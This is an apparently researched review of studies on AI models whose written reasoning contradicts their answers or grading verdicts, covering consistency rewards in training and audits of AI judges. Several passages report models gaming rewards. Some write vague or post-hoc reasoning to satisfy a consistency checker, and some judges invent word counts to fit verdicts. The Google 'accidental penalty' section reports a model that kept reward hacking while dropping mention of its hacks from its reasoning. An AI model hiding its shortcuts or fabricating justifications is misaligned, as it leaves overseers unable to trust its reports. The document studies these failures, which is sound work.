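The failed essay is the reverse of this case. Its feedback cites the right evidence and the right rule but gives the wrong verdict, which outcome-only training does not reward. Such training can explain the traffic cone response directly, because it rewards responses of that kind. It can explain the failed essay only indirectly, if rewarding correct answers that contradict bad reasoning also teaches the model to contradict good reasoning.

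That indirect effect is plausible, but some evidence goes against Cao and colleagues' finding. Huang and colleagues tested Video-R1-7B, a model trained with outcome rewards, on questions about videos. The model reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer in 18.4% of its responses, and reasoned incorrectly but gave a right answer in only 2.5%.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and Cao and colleagues also counted reasoning that reached no conclusion as inconsistent. Their results also varied by task. In one model's responses to visual puzzles, inconsistent responses with right answers outnumbered those with wrong answers, 12.9% to 3.6%. We can't assume training always produces the same kind of mismatch, and a single inconsistency rate doesn't show which kind a model is prone to.

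### Three patterns in law and medicine

Models without images show the problem too. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained a text-only Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from a Chinese judicial examination, some with several correct options. As accuracy rose, the share of inconsistent responses grew from 7% to 31%. The researchers sorted these responses into three patterns:

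| Pattern | What the reasoning concludes | What the model answers | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | All the options are wrong | One or more of the rejected options | Slight rise |
| Over-selection | Several options are right, such as B and C | Only some of them, such as B | Large rise |
| Dissociated answer | A particular option is right, such as B | An unrelated option, such as D | Large rise |

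A dissociated answer is plainly a contradictory verdict, and so is an answer that picks an option the reasoning has rejected. In over-selection, the reasoning supports both B and C but the answer is only B. Whether this is a contradiction depends on how many options the question allows. If it asks for every correct option, leaving out C contradicts the reasoning. If only one option can be right, the reasoning gives no basis for choosing B over C, so the answer is unsupported. A grader would make a similar error if it wrote that an essay met two criteria but gave marks for only one.

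Lin and colleagues suggest that training made the model reluctant to rule out wrong options, especially on hard questions. Their figures fit the idea that models abandon their reasoning when a question is difficult. After training, 42% of responses with wrong answers were inconsistent, compared with 23% of those with right answers.

The training still raised accuracy on the law questions from 29.3% to 58.5%, and the share of responses that were both right and consistent from 28.5% to 45.0%. On medical questions, that share rose from 42.5% to 57.8%. Jia and colleagues observed that reliability stalled, but these results show that it can improve under outcome-only training even where inconsistency increases.

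### Rewards for consistency

The obvious remedy is to reward consistency as well as the right answer. Choosing the size of the consistency reward is difficult, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

#### A bonus for right answers only

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in training an AI judge, which makes it the case closest to grading. The judge read a question and two responses, compared them in writing, and gave the number of the better one. During training, it sometimes concluded that response 2 was better and then answered 1. With only two possible answers, guesses are rewarded especially often.

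They added a second model to check whether the judge's reasoning matched its answer, and calculated the reward as

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format.

Taking each component as 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't, a response in the required format can earn three different rewards:

| Response | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 | 2.0 |
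| Right but inconsistent | 1 × 1.0 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but consistent | 0 × 1.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 0 × 1.0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the formula just added a consistency bonus of 0.5, a wrong but consistent response would earn 1.0, half the maximum. Multiplying by the result prevents this. The formula still gives a right but inconsistent response three quarters of the maximum, so a lucky guess remains worthwhile. It also gives the same 0.5 to a judge that correctly finds response 2 better but answers 1 and to a judge that misjudges the responses and answers accordingly.

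On one benchmark, the finished judge chose the response that people preferred in 71.9% of cases, more often than the earlier models in the comparison. That result reflects several changes to the training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the consistency reward, they saw more hallucination and couldn't get stable evaluations, but they don't report how often the judge contradicted itself with or without that reward.

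#### Shuffling the options

Huang and colleagues test consistency without asking another model for an opinion. Their method, ACRE, takes the reasoning that the model has written, shuffles the answer options, and has the model answer again from the same reasoning. If the reasoning really points to an option, the model should choose that option wherever it appears in the list. ACRE then adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

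- 1 if both answers are right.
- 0.9 if exactly one of them is right.
- 0.3 if both give the same wrong answer.
- 0 if they give different wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues chose 0.9 by trial, although it looks generous for a response that has just failed the test. Accuracy on the video test was 65.6% with a bonus of 0.9, 64.5% with 1.0 and 63.7% with 0.8. The generous bonus also reduces the penalty on sound reasoning. If the model reasons correctly but picks the wrong option, it still earns most of the bonus if it finds the right one after the shuffle. ACRE is unusual in giving some credit to the reasoning in a case like the failed essay, although the bonus also encourages the wrong answer that came with it.

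In tests on mathematics questions with images, the share of consistent responses fell from 85.2% to 81.3% under outcome-only training and reached 87.5% with ACRE. On the video test, it fell from 82.3% to 79.7% under outcome-only training and reached 82.8% with ACRE. Experts who checked 50 responses from each test found the same pattern, though six percentage points in a sample that size is only three responses. ACRE also raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics compared with outcome-only training. In a separate comparison, training with ACRE took about 24% longer.

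In a related method, Wang and colleagues cut off the reasoning partway, have the model finish it several times with slight noise added to the image, and give a higher reward when the answers vary less. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 7.7 points, depending on the training algorithm. However, a grader that failed the three-source essay on every attempt would earn the full consistency reward.

#### A small model that checks entailment

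Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether the question and the reasoning together entail the answer. They used about 90,000 of the responses that GPT-5 had labelled, keeping a fifth for testing. The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the test cases overall, but only 81% of the mathematics cases, where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

Their method, CORA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and consistency, then combines them:

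*A* = *α* × *A*_task + *β* × *A*_consistency.

The separation matters late in training, when all the responses to a question may be right and so earn identical rewards for correctness. If the program adds the rewards first, small differences in consistency then determine the whole advantage. Cao and colleagues tried this simpler version with their newer 7-billion-parameter model. Inconsistency fell to about 0.5% on two of the five tests, but accuracy was lower than with CORA on all five.

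For the two larger models, CORA reduced inconsistency on every test, in one case from 30.2% to 5.0%, and improved accuracy on most tests. Results for the smaller models were mixed. The 3-billion-parameter model's inconsistency rose from 10.1% to 15.1% on one mathematics test. On another mathematics test, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7% and its inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8%.

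On visual puzzles, that smallest model was inconsistent in 100% of its responses before CORA and 99.9% after, yet its accuracy rose from 51.1% to 63.4%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little for a consistency reward to evaluate. The puzzle result also shows that higher accuracy isn't evidence of better reasoning.

(Some of the paper's figures don't agree with each other. The main results give the newer 7-billion-parameter model an inconsistency rate of 15.8% on one mathematics test before CORA, while a breakdown of the same comparison implies about 61%.)

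#### Ranking the right answers

Jia and colleagues had a judge model compare all the right answers to a question and rank them by the quality of their reasoning. Each answer gets one point for every answer ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The program divides this total by the number of other right answers to get a score, then subtracts the group's average score to get an adjustment. If the judge ranks A first, B and C tied, and D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. These are added to the basic reward of 1 for a right answer, so A earns 1.5 and D earns 0.5. A wrong answer earns nothing, so even a badly reasoned right answer earns more than a wrong one.

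They compared ranking with two alternatives. One used a model that marked each reasoning step as true or false, and the other had a judge score each response separately. All the figures are averages over the five benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Right but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
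| Outcome and step scores | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Outcome and separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Outcome and ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Scoring the steps kept inconsistency low but also removed the gain in accuracy. The researchers think the scoring model performed worse as the trained model's responses drifted away from the scoring model's training data. Rewards also varied about 38% less when the researchers repeatedly ranked the same responses than when they scored each one separately.

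The effect on wrong answers is most relevant to the failed essay. After outcome-only training, about 13% of all responses were both wrong and inconsistent. With ranking, the figure was about 2%, even though the judge ranked only right answers and wrong ones still received no reward. Rewarding consistency between reasoning and answer in right responses seems to have made wrong responses more consistent too. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong responses had correct reasoning.

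### Does the process change, or only the text?

A consistency reward depends on what the model writes. There are at least three ways for a grader to earn it on the three-source essay:

- Count three sources and pass the essay.
- Decide to fail the essay first, then write that it has only one source.
- Write feedback so vague that a checker finds no contradiction.

Only the first is an improvement. The false count is worse than the original contradiction, because nobody can detect it without opening the essay.

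After training with CORA, the model gave the same right answer about the traffic cone, and its reasoning now agreed with that answer. The reasoning still noted that the cone looked smaller than the trailer, but it now treated the cone's "size and position" as signs that it was closer. The cone's position near the bottom of the picture is a good reason to think it was closer, but its smaller size isn't. It is hard to tell whether the model learned to use the position or fitted its argument to an answer it had already chosen.

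Cao and colleagues also found more consistently wrong responses when they used GPT-4o-mini as the checker instead of their own classifier. On a test of spatial questions, inconsistency was lower with GPT-4o-mini (about 6%, compared with 7.4%), but more responses were consistent and wrong (22.1%, compared with 19.0%). GPT-4o-mini would look like the better checker if judged by consistency alone, even though accuracy was almost three points lower.

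Lin and colleagues trained models with a consistency check, in which a small model reads only the reasoning, lists the options that the reasoning supports, and compares them with the final answer. When they used this check from the start of training, the models learned to be vague, and their responses became much shorter and more superficial. Training against a weak checker also made the reasoning simpler and lower in quality. That checker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, found only 40% of the inconsistencies that a much larger model found.

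To fix this, they started with a short stage that rewarded the model for discussing the options one at a time, which gave the checker something definite to compare. On the law questions, this method and some reworking of the training data raised consistency from 69.3% to 94.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.4%, but the share of responses that were both right and consistent rose from 45.0% to 54.4%. The reasoning itself also improved slightly. Experts who read 50 responses in each field gave it an average of 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.3 after outcome-only training.

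#### Google's accidental penalty

Google has described a case in which penalizing a model's written reasoning made that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reported that a training run had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

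In a comparable run without this penalty, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, but it shows that training can remove the signs of a fault from a model's text without fixing the fault.

The penalty for mentioning a shortcut was easy to avoid by leaving it out of the reasoning. Under a consistency reward, a model can remove a mismatch between its reasoning and its answer by changing either one. Whether it changes the right one probably depends on the rest of the reward. If a wrong "fail" earns nothing, the model gains little by inventing evidence for it, which is a good reason to reward consistency only when the verdict is right. Even then, the model may guess the right verdict and write a false argument to match.

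#### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

ACRE's shuffle test checks the model's process more directly than a comparison of texts does, because the model has to answer from its written reasoning. On the video test, the two answers matched in 49.8% of cases after outcome-only training and 74.6% with ACRE. Some improvement was expected, since ACRE trains the model on this test. On two other sets of video questions, the answers still matched in less than 30% of cases, partly because the reasoning often ended with a letter, as in "the answer is (C)", which referred to a different option after the shuffle.

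Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the influence of the reasoning more directly in small text-only models. They cut off the reasoning after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. Their score for causal importance is the average difference over all *T* tokens:

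CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T).

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of the answer after *k* tokens of reasoning, *p*_T is the probability after all of them, and JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A score near zero means the model was as likely to give its answer before reasoning as after.

Outcome-only training lowered this score on 19 of 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a score below 0.1. Causal importance and the clarity of the reasoning reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where causal importance and clarity both ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Counting sources is probably one of these tasks, so a grader trained only on its verdicts might learn to give them without using its written count.

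Yu and colleagues then rewarded causal importance directly, along with what they call sufficiency, and both measures improved without any loss of accuracy. Briefly training the model on good worked examples beforehand also helped. These results show that developers can reward more than the appearance of the text, at least in models of this size. The causal score could still be misleading if a model learned to answer badly whenever its reasoning was cut short.

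Neither reward guarantees a consistent verdict. Reasoning counts as sufficient if a second model gives the same answer when it reads the reasoning with the question and without it. Reasoning that reads "three sources, two required" would count as sufficient, because anyone would conclude that the essay passes. The measure doesn't compare that conclusion with the grader's verdict, so the grader could still write "fail".

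## Audits of AI judges that score with a rubric

Han and Kim documented a contradictory verdict from an AI judge that was checking whether a counsellor had ended a conversation with a summary. The judge correctly reported that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then marked the requirement "violated". It did this only when the requirement was in Korean and contained two negatives. Other audits approach the error less directly, for example by checking whether a judge's critique supports its verdict or whether its overall scores follow from its scores on each criterion.

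### One requirement in four wordings

The study has 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave in an emotional-support conversation, and each criterion comes in four wordings. For the closing summary they are roughly these:

| Wording | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation |
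| Conditional | If the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn |
| Exception | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn, unless the client has said that no summary is needed |

The first two wordings mean the same thing, and so do the last two. If a judge gives different verdicts to two wordings with the same meaning, an auditor can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing the right answer. Han and Kim call this change in verdict a structure flip.

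Seven models received each wording in Korean and in English. Six were inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, was a stronger model used as a reference. The judges assessed 60 support conversations from a public collection and 144 short constructed cases, in 51,744 requests. In most requests, the judge wrote a one-sentence rationale and then chose "met", "violated" or "not applicable". The table shows how often the six main judges flipped on the constructed cases.

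| Judge | Korean requirements | English requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% |

With Korean requirements, Claude Opus 5.5 flipped between the affirmative and negated wordings in 3.5% of cases and never flipped between the conditional and exception wordings. With English requirements, the rates were 0% and 2.2%, respectively. The researchers could not switch off Opus's ability to reason before answering, so its better results could come from the reasoning or from the model's general ability. Opus also failed to return 9.5% of its verdicts, nearly always because it reached the output limit. Only about 2% of its verdicts on the constructed Korean cases were missing, so this affects these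 flip rates less than the 9.5% figure suggests.

Claude drafted all the requirements and test cases, and no human reviewed them before the judges saw them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may therefore have had an advantage on text from a related model.

#### The inverted rule

For the closing summary, Han and Kim found 25 combinations of judge and case in which the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated wordings in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the other three wordings agreed and only the Korean negated wording produced a different verdict. In the first of these, which they describe in detail, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "met" for both English wordings and for the Korean affirmative one. For the Korean negated wording, it wrote that the counsellor did summarise in the final turn but still returned "violated".

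The affirmative wording requires the counsellor to summarise. The negated wording forbids finishing without a summary, so it requires the same thing. If a judge loses track of either negative, it reads the rule as a ban on summaries, so a counsellor who summarises appears to break it.

The rationale is true, but it doesn't repeat the rule, so the error isn't visible in it. Han and Kim conclude that reading rationales alone would not catch the error. A checker has to compare the rationale with both the requirement and the verdict, and interpret the double negative correctly.

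Negatives also made the judges disagree with each other. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the constructed cases with Korean requirements, kappa between judges from different companies was 0.83 for affirmative wordings and 0.51 for negated ones. For the closing summary, it was 0.62 for affirmative wordings and −0.05 for negated ones, though each figure rests on only 12 cases. Giving the judges an example that met the requirement and one that violated it raised the overall kappa for negated wordings only from 0.51 to 0.56. Rewriting the requirement in the affirmative looks like a better remedy and has no added cost.

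#### How many verdicts must be wrong

A flip rate gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a judge assesses *N* pairs of wordings and flips on a share *f* of them. It has given 2*N* verdicts, and each of the *fN* flipped pairs contains at least one wrong verdict, so

error rate ≥ *fN* / 2*N* = *f* / 2.

For GPT-5.4 nano with Korean requirements, at least 12% of these verdicts were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the minimum was 1.9%. The real error rates could be much higher, because a judge that makes the same mistake on both wordings doesn't flip. For example, a judge that always answered "met" would have a flip rate of zero.

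The calculation also assumes that the paired wordings are equivalent, which is less certain for some criteria than for the closing summary. In one pair, the first wording is whether the counsellor "asks at least one question" before giving advice, and the second is whether the counsellor avoids giving advice without having asked one. A counsellor who never gives advice has arguably satisfied the second wording, but it is less clear whether they have satisfied the first. The judge is instructed to answer "not applicable" when the situation doesn't arise, but some flips may still come from real ambiguity.

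A flip is also not necessarily a contradictory verdict, because a judge might misread the conversation under one wording and give a wrong rationale too. Han and Kim don't report how many flips came with a correct rationale. They also used no human labels, so the study measures the judges' consistency but can't measure their accuracy. It does establish that contradictory verdicts occur in a recent commercial model doing an ordinary rubric task, without any attempt to mislead the judge.

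### Whether the critique supports the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared critiques with verdicts directly in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They started with the HealthBench prompt, in which a judge considers one criterion, writes an explanation and then returns true or false. They then changed one part of this procedure at a time.

The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a very small model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each scored two other small models' answers to questions in medicine and science, for a total of eight settings. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, audited the judgments. It received the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict. The consistency score is the share of judgments that passed.

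The auditor's instructions cover more than contradictory verdicts. A critique also fails if it is too vague to justify the verdict, or if the verdict is "true" and the critique addresses only part of the criterion. If a judge calls an essay "well researched" and passes it under the two-source rule, the feedback would count as inconsistent, although nothing in it conflicts with the pass.

#### True-or-false verdicts and ratings

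In seven of the eight settings, critiques supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported ratings from 0 to 10. A rating gives the judge more ways to go wrong. If a critique describes one missing detail and the criterion requires that detail, the verdict should be "false", but it is less clear whether the rating should be 6 or 8. Ratings did worse even though the auditor's instructions allowed for small differences of this kind.

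Ratings looked more stable than true-or-false verdicts when the judge assessed the same answer five times, but part of that advantage comes from how Zhang and colleagues measured agreement. Suppose a judge returns "true" three times and "false" twice for one criterion. Only four of the ten possible pairs of verdicts match, so agreement is 40%. The same three-to-two split between ratings of 5 and 6 gives 94% agreement, because a pair that differs by one point still counts as 0.9.

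Developers have a separate reason to prefer ratings. When judges supply the rewards for training another model, tied answers give that model no information about which is better. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and the models trained with them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. A developer who picks the judging format by the quality of the trained model could easily choose the one with less consistent critiques.

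#### Verdict first or critique first

Critiques supported verdicts more often when the judge wrote the verdict first, again in seven of eight settings. A judge that has already written its verdict can write a critique to fit it, and it can defend any verdict if the critique doesn't have to be true. The result is still a little surprising, because a judge that starts with the critique can use it to decide the verdict.

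A grader that writes "fail" first can pass the audit by making up a count of one source to support that verdict, just as it could satisfy a consistency reward in training. If it instead counts three sources and then writes "fail", the verdict is just as wrong, but a checker can find the contradiction.

Han and Kim compared judges that wrote a rationale before the verdict with judges that wrote none. With a rationale, kappa between companies rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Korean requirements and from 0.71 to 0.78 for English ones. This is compatible with the previous result, which concerns agreement between a critique and a verdict in the same response rather than between the verdicts of different judges. Neither result measures accuracy, because judges can agree on a mistake.

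Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy, using the majority verdict of three larger models as the correct answer. Of the three arrangements (critique first, verdict first and no critique), verdict first was the most accurate in five of eight settings, so its advantage was not just in producing better justifications. Compared with critique first, however, it made the judges more lenient, so they accepted more of both the good and the bad answers.

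The researchers suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. That is plausible for a model with 3 billion parameters, and putting the verdict first helped most when that model supplied the training rewards. A stronger judge may lose less accuracy by writing its critique first. That order also has an advantage for anyone who wants to use the critique to check the verdict, because the judge writes the critique before it has written a verdict. As the interruption experiments showed, though, it may already have settled on one internally.

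#### One criterion at a time or all at once

Rubrics often have many criteria, and having the judge assess them all in one response takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. The 3-billion-parameter judge's critiques became much less consistent with its verdicts, while the results for gpt-oss-20b were mixed. The smaller judge also became more likely to answer "true" at every position in the list, especially near the start and middle.

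The batched prompt also replaced two worked examples of undesirable criteria with a short instruction and one brief example. A judge can easily invert its verdict on such criteria, so the shorter instructions could explain some of the lost consistency.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports the same trade-off between cost and accuracy for judges that check research reports and code. It also found that taking a majority vote over several verdicts helped, though each extra vote added less. Voting can remove occasional errors, but not a contradiction that the judge repeats every time.

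### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared AI judges' reasons with those of human experts. In their dataset, experts had chosen the better of two responses and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Each AI judge listed a fixed number of reasons, for example five, in order of importance and gave its own verdict.

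Another model matched the judge's reasons with the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a single broad reason could not earn credit for several. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is

RC = (1/*N*) Σₖ *S*ₖ / *H*ₖ,

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *S*ₖ is the total score for matched points in comparison *k*, and *H*ₖ is the number of points the experts made.

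In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B, objecting that response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. They also noted that B omitted a phrase the user requested. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of the experts' four points and o3-mini found none. o3-mini gave B credit for a heading that claimed its advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't check the length of A's.

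The best of 19 models achieved a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, choosing the experts' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

A judge that scores 0.4 may still have given good reasons more than 40% of the time, because it may have found real faults that the experts didn't mention. The experts made between three and seven points in each comparison, so a judge limited to five reasons can't match every point in the longest lists. The paper calls a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. The results give no evidence of hidden goals, and careless checking would explain them just as well.

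#### When good reasons and verdicts come apart

Rationale consistency compares a judge's reasons with other people's, so it can't show whether the judge followed its own. Wang and colleagues measured that separately when they trained judges of their own. They tried three rewards and counted how often the judge's rationale contradicted its final verdict:

| Reward | Rationale contradicts verdict |
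|---|---|
| 0.8 × rationale score + 0.2 × verdict score | 16.5% |
| Rationale score only | 7.8% |
| Rationale score × verdict score | 0.9% |

The verdict score is 1 if the judge gives the same verdict as the experts and 0 otherwise. If the rationale score is 0.5, the first reward gives the judge 0.6 for the right verdict and 0.4 for the wrong one, so the judge keeps two thirds of the reward even if its verdict does not follow from its rationale. The third reward multiplies the two scores, so the judge gets 0.5 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The R1-Reward formula uses the same kind of multiplication.

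Training on the rationale score alone produced fewer contradictions than training on the weighted sum. This seems odd, because the rationale score doesn't reward the verdict at all. One possible explanation is that the sum rewards the verdict as a separate task, so the judge can learn to write the reasons an expert would give but guess the verdict from other signs, and the two sometimes disagree. Without a reward for the verdict, training would do less to encourage verdicts that depart from the reasons.

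Benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem. The judge trained on the weighted sum contradicted itself about 18 times as often as the judge trained on the product, yet it averaged slightly higher on two tests of judging ability (85.5% compared with 84.6%).

There is no corresponding figure for a judge trained only on its verdicts, but the researchers examined how its reasons changed. Before training, 93.6% of the reasons cited specific evidence from the responses, but only 45.4% did afterwards. The rest appealed to general standards or to style, as in "Response B is more detailed". Such reasons seldom contradict a verdict because they fit almost any verdict, so a low contradiction rate for this judge would mean very little.

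### Overall scores that don't follow from the criteria

Many rubrics ask the judge to score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely the scores and the verdict are related. The judges compared pairs of responses from Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user questions. For each pair, a judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much weight each deserved, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

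The researchers then tried to predict the overall score *o* from the five criterion scores:

*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂ + β₃*f*₃ + β₄*f*₄ + β₅*f*₅ + ε.

Each *f* is a criterion score, each β is the weight that fits the judge's verdicts best, and ε is what remains unexplained. They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in overall scores that the better of the two versions explains. A judge that always gave the average of its five criterion scores would reach 100%. The table shows the share left unexplained.

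| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These judges are all old models, but the gap is large. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judges without reasoning, its criterion scores are almost no help in predicting its overall verdict.

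Some of the unexplained variation is legitimate. The judge's instructions were to adjust the weights to the subject, so it might reasonably give more weight to correctness in a mathematics question and to style in a poem. A formula with fixed weights counts that adjustment as unexplained. The program also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't find a verdict in the response, which adds variation unrelated to the judge's assessment.

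An overall verdict clearly contradicts the criterion scores only when no reasonable weighting could produce it, for instance when a judge prefers response A on all five criteria but B overall. Feuer and colleagues don't count such cases separately. Their measure is more useful for detecting that something is wrong with a judge than for identifying which responses need review.

The rank correlation between scores on different criteria was above 0.93 for most pairs, so a response that did well on one criterion usually did well on the others. Correctness and style shouldn't be that closely linked. The judges may have formed a general impression first and scored every criterion to match, which would make their scores consistent without making them more accurate.

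A leaderboard can hide all of this. After the benchmark converted verdicts into rankings, as it usually does, the same kind of formula explained 99.8% of the variation. A simpler safeguard is to stop asking the judge for an overall verdict. In HealthBench, a program adds up the points, so the total always follows from the individual verdicts. A contradiction can then occur only within a single criterion, between the judge's explanation and its true-or-false verdict.

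### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A common way to test a judge is to repeat the same request and see whether the verdict changes. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) also checked whether the reasons changed. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented employee records. Each model then judged every text 90 times, at temperature 0 to minimise random variation.

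Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. To compare the reasons, a program extracted the key part of each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped the ones that were nearly identical. Reasoning stability is the size of the largest group as a share of all runs:

reasoning stability = runs in the largest group / all runs.

Stability was 99.2% when the judges checked whether a review contained a specific phrase, but 19.4% when they checked whether it had at most 200 words. On the length check, they kept returning the same verdict while reporting different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another.

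Neither of those counts contradicts a "yes", because both are under 200. But a text has only one correct word count. If every justification stated a count, at most about 19% could have been right on average, because the correct count can't appear more often than the most common one. The true share could be somewhat different, because the program used simple patterns to find the count and may sometimes have picked up the limit of 200 instead. Still, a judge that passes a 150-word text after counting 185 words is right by luck. With a 205-word text, a similar miscount could lead to a wrong verdict that the false count appears to support.

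Shergadwala argues that the judges invented the numbers to justify decisions they had already made, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The judges wrote each justification before the answer, and a rough estimate well below the limit would also give unstable counts and a stable "yes". Deciding between these explanations would require changing the count in the justification and checking whether the answer changed to match.

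Unstable reasons are less of a concern when the criterion is a matter of taste. Stability was only 35% for whether a career statement felt "action-oriented", partly because the judges cited different words, such as "transform" and "lead", which can both be good examples. Low stability is worrying when only one piece of evidence is correct, as with a word count or the number of sources in an essay. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks, which would prevent miscounts.

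### Different answers to different forms of the question

Judges can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B score responses one at a time and compare them in pairs. In 23.3% of cases, the scores conflicted with the comparisons, as when the response with the lower score won the comparison. In 15.2%, the comparisons conflicted with each other, as when the judge ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A.

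Using the probabilities behind the score reduced the first rate to 14.9%. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the method records 4.4 instead of 4, so fewer responses get the same score. Using probabilities in a similar way in the comparisons reduced the second rate to 4.4%.

Prompt-reverse inconsistency is a related fault in which a model picks out the correct answers from a list, then the incorrect ones, and the two selections overlap or leave some answers out. As with structure flips, at least one of the responses must be wrong, but each may look coherent on its own.

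## AI grading of students' work

The best evidence that contradictory verdicts are not a large problem in grading comes from essays. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models score 5,269 essays and explain each score. The scores agreed poorly with human graders' scores, but they generally fitted the models' own feedback. Essays scored higher when they received more praise and lower when they received more criticism. However, researchers who read feedback on exams and proofs one item at a time have found responses in which the explanation and the mark conflict.

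### Praise, criticism and essay scores

The essays came from students in grades 7 to 10 and from undergraduates learning English. Each model received the question, the rubric and the essay. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, are much less capable than today's best models.

Mathew and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

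QWK = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)².

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives score *i* and the other gives score *j*, *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance, and *N* is the number of possible scores. On a six-point scale, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/25 and a five-point disagreement has a weight of 1. Pairs of human graders reached 0.72 on both sets of school essays. No model scored above 0.30 on those sets or above 0.34 on the undergraduates' essays.

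The models avoided extreme scores, so they gave weak essays higher scores than human graders did and strong essays lower ones. They gave generous marks to short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question, and they deducted marks from good essays for small spelling and grammar errors. These are differences in standards. A model that deducts marks for spelling and explains the deduction in its feedback is consistent, even if a teacher would have ignored the errors.

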